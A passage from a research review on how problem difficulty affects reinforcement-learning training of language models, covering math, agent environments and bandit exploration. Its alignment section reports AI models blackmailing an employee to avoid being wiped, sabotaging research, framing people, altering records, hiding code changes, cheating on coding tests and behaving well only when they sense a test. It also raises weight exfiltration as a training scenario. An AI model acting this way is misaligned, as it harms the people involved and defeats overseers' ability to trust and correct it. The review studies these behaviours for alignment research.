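| 1.5 billion | **38.4%** | 36.6% |
| 3 billion | 46.9% | **47.0%** |

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving out levels 4 and 5 improved accuracy on those same levels. These are its scores by level, averaged over the four subjects:

| Test level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on levels 1–3 | 65.0% | 46.2% | **43.3%** | **29.0%** | **14.9%** |
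| Trained on levels 1–5 | **65.8%** | **47.6%** | 41.6% | 24.9% | 12.5% |

Less data doesn't explain the advantage of training on levels 1–3. When Yadav and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random sample of the same size from all five levels, it did worse than when trained on the full dataset. But the lead on the hardest problems is uncertain. With 661 test problems at level 4 and 716 at level 5, two equally good models could differ by four or five points by chance. About two thirds of the lead at level 4 comes from geometry, where accuracy rose from 12.0% to 23.2%, while in number theory the two models tied. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training on levels 1–3 gave a higher score at level 4 (38.1% against 36.7%) but a lower one at level 1 (70.9% against 75.8%).

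They conclude that models this small lack the capacity for the hardest problems, which then add only noise. Several details of the training could have produced the same results in a model that was capable of learning from them:

- They sampled only 4 answers per problem. At a pass rate of 12.5%, all 4 fail 59% of the time, compared with 34% for a group of 8.
- They limited answers to 768 tokens and left any that reached the limit out of the updates, so the model could not learn from a correct solution that needed more space.
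- An answer that the scoring program couldn't read cost 6 points, while a wrong answer at level 5 cost 2.3. If three answers were wrong and the fourth was unreadable, training would still reinforce the three wrong ones. This would happen more often on hard problems. In tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no readable answer to 18.1% of level-5 problems, compared with 8.1% or less at every other level.

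Giving 8 points for a correct answer at level 5 and 3 at level 1 was meant to strengthen the signal from hard problems. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels most of this difference. A group with one correct and three wrong answers produces almost the same advantages at every level.

### How both results can hold

The two studies use "hard" differently. Yadav and colleagues count all of GSM8K and levels 1–3 of MATH as low difficulty, so their low-difficulty group would include every problem in Pikus and colleagues' hardest GSM8K set.

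The models also differed in size. Pikus and colleagues trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on problems that the models soon began to solve, as the share of useful updates shows. Yadav and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on problems that the models mostly kept failing. Both results fit the rule of choosing problems that the model fails often but not always. Yadav and colleagues expect their trend to reverse for much larger models but didn't test any.

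The studies also made different comparisons. Pikus and colleagues replaced easy problems with hard ones while keeping the total number of problems fixed. Yadav and colleagues added hard problems to easy ones and never trained on hard problems alone.

A third study, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), supports the rule more directly, because it measured difficulty by the model's own attempts and used problems that are hard for it. It had two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, attempt each training problem 8 times, and then trained them on easy, medium or hard problems, where hard meant 8 failures out of 8. Medium problems gave the largest gains and hard ones the smallest. Easy and medium problems together worked better than the full dataset.

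They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on single problems, 10 from each group. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also improved it, but many reduced it sharply, sometimes below the original model's accuracy. In one harmful case, the model answered a geometry problem with just the number 40 and no reasoning. The number was right, so the program rewarded it, and GRPO reinforced the habit of guessing. This shortcut differs from "repeat the winner", and in this case the model learned it from hard problems.

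### Problems the model almost never solves

A model may not learn from the very hard problems in a mixture. *POPE* (2026) reports that when a model has almost no chance of solving a problem even once in many attempts, training stalls on that problem, and larger batches or longer runs don't help. The model still keeps improving on easy problems. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that training on a mixture mostly improved performance on easy problems. Training only on hard problems let the model solve a wider range of problems, but when it went on too long, the model began to forget how to solve easy ones.

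Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They first trained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then used GRPO with a reward for each correct answer. Training on the rare digits at first increased the share of pictures that the network got right at least once in several attempts. With more training, the share fell because the network got worse at the common digits.

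*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a possible remedy on a simplified decision task. Easy problems contained only easy decisions, while each hard problem contained four difficult ones. GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. Adding hints based on worked reasoning during training raised accuracy on hard problems to 99.5%, measured without hints. Each run used an average of only 7.4 successful hinted answers, which was enough because the same difficult decisions came up in many problems.

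The worked reasoning was deliberately wrong for three of the eight types of difficult decision. Supervised fine-tuning on this reasoning reached only 12.8% on hard problems, because the model learned the errors too. A developer with an oracle as reliable as UCB could first train the model to imitate the oracle, then start reinforcement learning once the model sometimes succeeds by itself.

Before discarding a problem as unlearnable, a developer should have the model attempt it enough times to measure its pass rate reliably. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined a group of problems that earlier researchers had called unlearnable. Membership in the group was much less stable than the label implies, and performance on these problems did improve on average, at about a third of the normal rate.

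More attempts also make a hard problem more useful. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 8 attempts includes at least one success 8% of the time, while a group of 64 does so 47% of the time but takes eight times the compute. *DARE* (2026) describes a method that draws mostly medium problems, gives hard ones extra attempts, and uses easy ones to teach the model to give shorter answers. Since pass rates change as the model learns, the method also updates its difficulty estimates during training.

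### Ordering tasks from easy to hard

Many decisions require a series of actions, and the model finds out only after the last one whether it succeeded. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied difficulty in five text environments of this kind. The agents had to find products in an online shop (WebShop), answer questions with a search engine (SearchQA), craft items in a game (TextCraft), do household chores (ALFWorld) and carry out instructions in a grid of rooms (BabyAI).

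They divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard halves, according to how well Qwen2.5 7B did on them in 8 attempts. They then trained that model and its 3-billion-parameter version with GRPO, using 8 attempts per task. These are the average scores across the five environments, calculated from the paper's results on all test tasks:

| Training tasks | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
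| None | 25.7 | 37.4 |
| Easy only | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Hard only | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| Both, mixed together | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| Easy, then hard | **77.4** | **79.1** |
| Hard, then easy | 75.7 | 76.9 |

Training on either half greatly improved performance on the other. In WebShop, training the 7B model on easy tasks raised its score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5, while training on hard tasks instead raised it to 81.4. Transfer was much better than Kordi and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning. One reason is probably that a new agent has to learn mostly the same things, such as which commands work, for easy and hard tasks in the same environment. Transfer was weaker in SearchQA, where easy training raised the 7B model's score on hard questions only from 10.4 to 21.1.

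The larger model did better when trained on the hard half of the tasks than on the easy half in four of the five environments, and the smaller model did so in two. This fits the explanation of the two GRPO studies, but the comparison covers only two models and uses the same difficulty labels for both.

Xi and colleagues say that training on easy tasks first and hard ones second works best in most cases, but it came first in only 5 of the 10 combinations of model and environment. It beat the mixture in 7 of the 10, but its average lead was only 1.0 points for the 3B model and 0.2 for the 7B model. They don't report how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training, so this lead may be due to chance.

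The evidence that easy-to-hard is better than hard-to-easy is stronger, since easy-to-hard did better in 9 of the 10 comparisons. The group calculation suggests this is because a model that has trained on easy tasks is less likely to fail every attempt at a hard one. Before training, the 3B model scored 2.3 on hard TextCraft tasks. At a pass rate of 2.3%, all 8 attempts would fail 83% of the time. After training on easy tasks, it scored 49.4 on the hard ones, and at that pass rate a group of 8 would almost never fail completely. The real figures would be less extreme, because pass rates vary from task to task. The model that went on to train on hard tasks reached 52.9 on them, compared with 42.2 for the one trained only on hard tasks.

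Training on easy tasks last can also undo some of the gains from hard ones. When the 7B model trained on easy tasks after hard ones, it scored lower on hard tests than after hard training alone in four of the five environments, by up to 6.1 points.

### Keeping skills in other environments

Transfer to different environments was much weaker. On average, Xi and colleagues' 3B agents gained 51 points in the environment where they trained and their 7B agents gained 41, but both gained only about 3 points in the others. Some scores fell, such as the 7B agent's score in WebShop, which dropped from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on this list.

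In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for features of an environment that limit this kind of damage. They used four environments, which were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target). They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three, running each experiment with three random seeds.

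They proposed two features that might matter. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters. The other is how much planning a task needs, measured by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The last column below is calculated from their success rates in runs that started from a model with some prior supervised training on three of the environments.

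| Training environment | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

The two environments that did the least damage scored fairly high on both features. Realism didn't seem to matter, since the abstract puzzle did less damage than the household simulation. The second feature partly measures difficulty, because an environment where the agent usually fails will average close to 50 steps.

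Agents might also forget less in a hard environment simply because they learn less there. To check this, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until its success rate in Sokoban rose by 68 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's 61 in its own environment. Its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than the ALFWorld agent's 6.7.

Four environments are too few to show a general pattern, as the researchers acknowledge, and ALFWorld may not rank last for other models. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training in ALFWorld improved performance in other environments by 4.9 points for the 3B model and 3.1 points for the 7B model.

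The evidence is better for the first feature because Liu, Guan and colleagues changed it directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page in an ALFWorld room. The tasks and rewards stayed the same. The average loss in other environments shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3 for the agent trained in WebShop, from 6.7 to 5.5 for ALFWorld and from 3.7 to 2.5 for Sokoban. Liu, Guan and colleagues warn that too much added text makes the task hard to learn.

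The supervised training before GRPO, which covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, also affected how well the agent retained its skills in other environments. After GRPO training in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell by 11% of its starting value with the supervised training and by 56% without it. But after GRPO training in WebShop, success in Sokoban, which had been left out of the supervised training, fell by 36% with the supervised training and rose by 2% without it.

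Agents that reasoned step by step before acting also usually kept more of their skills. Of two agents trained in ALFWorld without the supervised preparation, the one with reasoning turned off had a slightly higher success rate there (77% versus 73%) but a much lower one in WebShop (0.8% versus 15.2%).

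## Hard decisions with no known best answer

UCB gives a consistent answer to any bandit problem, however close the arms are in value. No comparable algorithm exists for ethical dilemmas or conflicts between instructions. A developer has to get those answers from people or other language models, and both are least reliable on the cases where she most needs answers.

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that helps its users unless helping would cause serious harm. Two simpler rules, "do what the user asks" and "refuse anything that sounds dangerous", both give the right answer to most everyday requests. They go wrong on requests that are more or less harmful than they sound. The training set should therefore contain many of these requests, so that the model can learn the intended rule instead of a simpler one. But thoughtful people often disagree about the right answers, and each wrong answer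 in the training set rewards the model for following one of the simpler rules.

A simple calculation shows how quickly wrong answers can cancel the benefit of hard cases. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the sound rule and the shortcut disagree on a share d of the cases, and the training answers are wrong on a share e of those. The sound rule then matches the training answers more often than the shortcut does by this margin:

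lead = d × (1 − 2e)

Suppose a sound rule and a shortcut disagree on 10% of an easy training set, and 5% of the answers to those cases are wrong. The sound rule then matches the answers on 9 percentage points more of the set than the shortcut does. If the rules disagree on half of a hard set and 40% of those answers are wrong, the lead is 10 points, so the hard cases give the developer almost no advantage. If the error rate exceeds 50%, training favours the shortcut, which could happen if the people rating the answers prefer agreeable ones. The error rate is zero when UCB is the oracle, but it has no clear value for some dilemmas because several answers are defensible.

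### Anthropic's two sets of dilemmas

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in honeypots, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical. In the best-known one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that the employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research. In the other two, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in most of the experiments, misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three honeypots.

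The first step was to train on scenarios like those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, and a language model judge kept only the transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%, even though they all showed the right choice in situations very close to the test.

Kutasov and colleagues then generated the answers with added instructions that encouraged the model to think about honesty, norms and human oversight, and removed these instructions before training. The AI still resisted the temptation in every transcript, but its answers contained more reasoning about why. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with more data.

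They also built a quite different set, called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Usually, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. This set achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens, while the largest honeypot set had 28 times as many.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
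|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

(The last figure is inferred. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the advice set reduced the rate to zero, but they later describe a rise to 19% as a 19-fold difference, which implies 1%.)

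Claude also wrote the advice set. It drafted scenarios from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and revised them to sound more realistic. It then answered each one and rewrote the answer using the relevant section. In a randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and he is considering 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a number. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system act without approval only where the action is easy to reverse.

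This experiment doesn't isolate difficulty. The two sets also differ in who faces the dilemma, whether the AI acts or only talks, how much reasoning the answers show, and how Claude produced them. It's also debatable whether one set is harder. The honeypots pose an easy moral question, since hardly anyone thinks an AI should blackmail an employee to avoid being wiped, but they put the AI under pressure to do the wrong thing. The advice questions put less pressure on the AI, but the right answer is much less clear. To test the effect of difficulty, a developer would need an equally large set of easy advice questions, with answers written in the same way.

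The closest thing to a control suggests that hard questions do little by themselves. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final rewriting of the answers, the model trained on the advice set misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than before training. Skipping the revision of the questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

Written reasoning may help because the same action can follow from many rules. An AI might pass up a chance to sabotage a rival because sabotage is wrong, because it might get caught, or because it was busy with another task. All three reasons fit a training answer that shows only the choice, and adding an explanation rules some of them out. This is a hypothesis, and a model can learn to write good reasons without acting on them. Chen and colleagues' models, for example, sometimes calculated UCB scores but did not use them to choose.

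The model trained on the advice set also did better overall than the models trained on honeypots on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained partly on honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This looks like a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, although the two released models differ in many other ways.

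The advice set could also teach a shortcut. In the power-grid example, Claude hands the decision back to the people in charge. A model that had learned only to defer to humans would also pass the blackmail test, so a low score there isn't enough to tell whether the model learned to weigh the considerations. The broader assessment makes it less likely that the model learned only to defer, but doesn't rule it out.

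Kutasov and colleagues also added variety to reinforcement-learning tasks in which users make harmful requests. They left the requests unchanged but added descriptions of unneeded software tools and more varied background instructions. Mixing in these versions made the model improve somewhat faster on the honeypots. The change resembles the irrelevant text that Liu, Guan and colleagues added to their agents' environments. However, some of the new instructions also made the requests harder to judge by describing situations in which helping might be acceptable.

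### OpenAI's reward for good judgement

A developer can also train a model on dilemmas by listing what a good answer should do instead of writing one. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used a language model to generate conversations that each call for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of twelve fields. Each conversation came with its own grading criteria.

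In one example, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes. This would require new firmware while most of the robots are working. A reply scores higher if it proposes the lowest-risk plan that could work, limits the update to a few robots on their chargers, sets clear conditions for stopping, and states the remaining risk honestly. People may find it easier to agree on these criteria than on one ideal reply.

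The generator was meant to produce challenging cases, in which neither general helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be enough. According to the disagreement argument, these are the right cases to train on. But Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't vary difficulty or train a model on easy conversations for comparison, so their results can't show whether the challenging cases were necessary.

They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on only the usual data with the same amount of computing. The model trained on the mix did better on 44 of 53 outside tests, which covered topics including deception, cheating on coding tasks and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

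Training in one field also improved the model in others. When the added conversations covered only health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the health conversations as similar to typical health training data, so the conversations may not have been unusually hard. If so, broad improvement may depend more on what the training rewards than on how difficult the conversations are.

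In another experiment, they trained a model on the same conversations from all the fields but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good judgement improved significantly on seven. As in Anthropic's experiment without rewritten answers, challenging questions did little unless the training also rewarded the right qualities in the answers.

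Part of the improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusing is often right on tests that invite misconduct, so a model could raise its score just by becoming more cautious. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on questions that neither refused, and the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

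### Training on the decisions that matter most

The forum essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for going further and training models directly on the high-stakes decisions that worry developers. In one proposed scenario, a user argues persuasively that the model should copy its weights out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, a strong argument leads the model to reinterpret its goals. In a third, the model realises it could influence people into running the world in a way almost everyone would prefer. A small share of such cases, in many different settings, might be enough.

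The reasoning comes from experience with image recognition. A network trained on forks with three to five tines will probably struggle with a fork that has two or six, even if the rest of the picture is familiar. The remedy is to include such borderline cases in the training data and decide in advance how the network should classify them. Similarly, a model that has learned to be helpful and harmless in small tasks may not apply those habits to a decision about its own control.

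A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog illustrates the danger of covering too few situations. After developers had made progress on the blackmail tests, researchers tested AI agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found them altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a human who was acting on their behalf.

The essay's author has doubts about the proposal. If most of a model's training rewards one kind of behaviour and a few examples describe its goal as something else, a model that reasons well might conclude that those examples are false. Training it to reach the approved conclusion could then give developers false confidence. The analogy with forks also leaves the main problem unsolved, because someone still has to decide what the model should do in each borderline case.

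Another objection is that a model may recognise contrived scenarios as tests, and could then learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test. If every hard training case looks artificial, training would not correct this, because the model would behave well in all of them. More dramatic scenarios might make the problem worse, since few real users ask an AI to escape from its developer.

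Some evidence supports this concern. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one speaker said that, as they understood it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness came mostly from its alignment fine-tuning.

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 is less clear. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* summarises Anthropic's report on that model, which still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, even though it wasn't trained on honeypot-like prompts. But when Anthropic altered the models' internal activity to suppress such thoughts, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more and Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The commentary's author guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave. Anthropic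 hypothesises that training the model to consider the motives behind users' requests contributed to its awareness of being tested. If so, even realistic dilemmas could have this effect.

The same commentator suggested training a model on openly hypothetical scenarios and then training it to behave identically in realistic ones, so that its behavior wouldn't depend on whether it thought it was in a test. One reader objected that this could teach the model to hide what it has noticed, since it would have to reason as if it hadn't seen the signs of a test.

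Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed the problem by including 16 tests built from real user traffic. Their model did better on 14 of these, so its gains aren't limited to artificial scenarios. However, the average gain on the 16 tests was only 3.6 points, while the published averages imply a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model recognizing that it was being tested could explain some of the difference, but ordinary users may also give a model fewer chances to misbehave.

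### An evaluator trained on easy problems

An older proposal doesn't need answers to hard problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They trained an evaluator on easy problems, for which people can supply reliable answers, and used it to judge attempts at hard ones. They gave the models questions and solutions for levels 1–3 of MATH, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

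Their evaluator estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. One way to use it is weighted voting:

1. A model writes many solutions to the same problem.
2. The evaluator scores each solution.
3. A program adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer.
4. The answer with the highest total wins.

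If three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, while two give 15 and score 0.7 and 0.6, majority voting picks 12 but weighted voting picks 15. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting beat majority voting, with a larger advantage on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH-500.

They also used the evaluator to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Their best model with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0% on MATH-500, five problems more than the previous best model (33.0%), which other researchers had trained on all five levels. On hard problems alone, training with the evaluator's rewards raised accuracy from 12.2% to 14.9% with one dataset and from 14.9% to 16.0% with another. The percentages imply about 262 hard problems, so the models solved about seven more with the first dataset and three more with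 the second.

Adding hard questions could also lower scores. With DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, a model trained on easy questions scored 16.0% on hard problems. When Sun and colleagues added hard questions and used the evaluator to judge the answers, the score fell to 10.7%. The evaluator was therefore more useful for choosing among finished solutions than for providing reliable training rewards.

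These experiments used Llemma, a mathematics model that is now old and weak. Another 2024 paper, *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, trained small models to send helpful signals to larger ones. After training only on levels 1–3, the small models also improved the larger ones' results on levels 4 and 5. This is evidence that training on easy math problems can help with hard ones, but it doesn't show how much better the small models would have been if trained on hard problems.

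The method would probably work less well for ethical dilemmas. A hard mathematics problem often consists of steps that also appear in easy ones, so an evaluator can check a solution step by step. A dilemma is often hard because two principles conflict, and easy cases may contain no such conflict. An evaluator trained on cases where "do what the user asks" is always right could learn that rule and then reward following it in hard cases. Researchers can discover such a mistake in mathematics because they know the final answers, but they have no known answer to a real dilemma against which to check the evaluator.

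A possible example comes from Kutasov and colleagues. Besides the language-model judge, they tried selecting honeypot transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, which scores answers by what people are likely to prefer. Training on its selections reduced misbehaviour even less than training on the judge's. They think the preference model was a poor guide to appropriate behaviour in these situations. At the time, nearly all of Claude's alignment training used ordinary chats, in which the AI had no tools and could not act on its own.

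## Testing whether the model learned the rule or a shortcut

A researcher can calculate what UCB would do after any bandit history, which gives her an answer key that real dilemmas lack. She can use it to test whether a fine-tuned model follows UCB's rule or a simpler one that usually leads to the same choice. The win rates that Nie and colleagues published don't distinguish between the two, because they depend only on total reward, and a model can earn a high reward without exploring properly.

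### How a greedy model can earn a high reward

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran into this issue when GPT-4 played 100 rounds of their hard problem, which has five arms and a gap of 0.2. They compared GPT-4 with UCB, the greedy algorithm and Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible average at random for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. The table scales rewards so that always choosing the best arm would average 1 and never choosing it would average 0.

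| | Median reward | Runs without the best arm in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, more random output | 0.70 | 40% |
| GPT-4, most successful prompt | 0.47 | 0% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm in five of its 10 runs. Reward alone didn't reveal this problem in the original test, where GPT-4 earned more than UCB with the basic prompt and less with the prompt that made it explore. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the test to 500 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned much less than UCB.

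An agent that almost immediately commits to one arm earns the full reward whenever that arm is the best. If this happens in half of its runs, its average score is about 0.5 after both 100 and 10,000 rounds. UCB scores about the same over the first 100 rounds because it spends many of them on poor arms, but its score keeps rising. Short runs are also noisy. Over 100 rounds, random variation in the rewards typically moves a single run's score by about 0.25 on this scale, and each GPT-4 figure is the median of only 10 runs.

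Easy test problems make a model's failure to explore harder to see. On a problem with four arms and a gap of 0.5, GPT-4 chose almost greedily with most prompts, but it earned high rewards and didn't stop choosing the best arm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues think very little exploration is enough on such problems, and they warn against treating success on them as evidence that a model would explore well on harder ones.

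### Measures of exploration

Researchers therefore also look at which arms a model chooses. Three measures cover the main ways to go wrong:

- **Best-arm share** is the share of rounds so far in which the model chose the best arm. It should rise as the model learns.
- **Least-tried share** is the number of arms times the tries of the least-tried arm, divided by the rounds so far. It is 100% if the model has tried every arm equally often and 0% if it has never tried one of them. It should start high and fall.
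- **Suffix failure** at round t means that the model never chooses the best arm from round t to the end of the run. The suffix failure rate is the share of runs in which this happens.

A high suffix failure rate suggests greedy behaviour, while a least-tried share that stays high suggests that the model keeps spreading its choices and doesn't use what it has learned. GPT-4 did this when the prompt asked for a probability for each arm. It had no suffix failures, but its median reward was only 0.33.

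Nie and colleagues published the first two measures for UCB and for language models without fine-tuning, averaged over their problems with rewards of 0 and 1:

| | Best-arm share, round 100 | Best-arm share, round 1,000 | Least-tried share, round 100 | Least-tried share, round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 32.7% | 65.0% | 82.3% | 15.3% |
| Flash, summary | 9.3% | 10.7% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| Flash, algorithm-guided support | 14.4% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 1.1% |
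| Gemini 1.5 Pro, summary | 15.1% | 23.5% | 79.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 9B, summary | 5.8% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 16.5% |

The trend in the least-tried arm's share of choices matters more than its final value. Gemma 9B ends with nearly the same share as UCB, but its share rises over the run while UCB's falls, and Gemma rarely chooses the best arm.

Flash with summaries almost never went back to its least-tried arm after round 100. Multiplying the least-tried share by the number of rounds gives the number of times the least-tried arm was chosen, multiplied by the number of arms. For Flash, this figure is about 10 at round 100 and 11 at round 1,000, while for UCB it rises from 82 to 153. If Flash had chosen its least-tried arm once in every run, the figure would be 12.5, the average of 5 and 20 arms, so in some runs it must have left at least one arm untried.

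Pro explored almost as widely as UCB in the first 100 rounds but chose the best arm in only 23.5% of all rounds, which suggests that it didn't act on the results of its exploration.

Nie and colleagues don't report these measures for their fine-tuned models, where they would be most useful. If the easy-trained model learned to repeat the winner, its least-tried share should fall much faster than UCB's on hard problems, and it should have more suffix failures than the hard-trained model.

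### The shape of the regret curve

For the fine-tuned models, Nie and colleagues instead fitted a formula to the way regret grows over a run of T rounds:

regret = λ₁ × (log T)^α / gap + β × T + λ₂

The first term grows more slowly over time, as it does for a good algorithm. The second grows by the same amount every round, so a positive β means the model has stopped improving. On a problem with a gap of 0.2, a β of 0.05 means the model still picks a wrong arm in a quarter of rounds, however long the run lasts. A good agent has a β of zero and a small α.

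The size of α matters because a large α can make the first term look like a straight line over a limited run. With an α of about 6.6, the first term doubles between round 500 and round 1,000, just as the linear term does. A β of zero is therefore weak evidence of good exploration unless α is also small.

After fine-tuning, Flash's regret did not grow linearly, and its α was lower. On the harder problems, far fewer language models reached a β of zero, meaning no linear growth in regret, though the fine-tuned ones generally did better than the rest. Gemma 2B and 9B had linear regret with nearly every method.

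These fits suggest that the fine-tuned models kept learning during a run, but they don't show which rule the models learned. Suppose a model settles on a poor arm in 10% of its runs and makes no mistakes in the others. With a gap of 0.2, its average β is 0.02. A model that errs in 10% of rounds in every run has the same β, although it never abandons the best arm. The suffix failure rate would distinguish the two models.

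### What models learned from imitating UCB

Chen and colleagues measured suffix failures in trained models, which makes theirs the most direct evidence on what imitation teaches. They gave Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters a summary of each arm's tries and average reward, and had them reason in writing before choosing. They compared four kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning on UCB's choices, with the full calculation written out.
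- Reinforcement learning on the rewards from the bandit problem itself.
- Reinforcement learning on a reward with the luck removed: 1 for choosing the best arm, 0 for the worst, and a value in between for the others, according to their true averages.
- Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for choosing the same arm as UCB and 0 for any other.

The last method also trains the model to imitate UCB, but doesn't show it how UCB reaches its choices. In each reinforcement learning update, the models played 64 new problems for 50 rounds each, which made 1.6 million decisions over all 500 updates. The supervised version used about 33,000 examples, six times each.

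They then tested each model in 64 runs of 300 rounds, six times the training length. These are the results for the larger model, trained and tested on five-armed problems with bell-curve rewards:

| | Average reward | Best-arm share | Greedy choices | Runs without the best arm from round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0 |
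| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3 |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 |
| Supervised | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 |
| Rewarded by the bandit | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 3 |
| Rewarded without luck | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6 |

All four kinds of training carried over to the longer runs. The supervised model's best-arm share rose from 69.4% after 50 rounds to 81.3% after 300, and the share for the model rewarded for matching UCB rose from 70.7% to 85.7%. Both models earned slightly more than UCB. But the greedy algorithm also earned slightly more than Thompson sampling, even though it stopped choosing the best arm in a quarter of its runs.

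Chen and colleagues conclude that training makes models more likely to stop exploring too early. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm, while every trained version did in some runs. The trained models' runs also split into two groups, one in which the model nearly always chose the best arm and one in which it hardly ever did.

This conclusion rests on only a few failures. If two agents were equally likely to fail, a six-to-none split in failures would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and a four-to-none split about 12% of the time. The supervised model failed in only one more run than UCB, its teacher, so it may be accurately copying UCB's failures.

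The results for the smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters, only partly fit the conclusion. Before training, it lost the best arm in 8 of 64 runs. That number fell to 6 after supervised training and to 1 with the reward that removes luck, but rose to 11 with the reward for matching UCB. The untrained model was already greedy in 86% of the first 50 rounds, compared with 49% for the larger one, so training had less exploration to remove.

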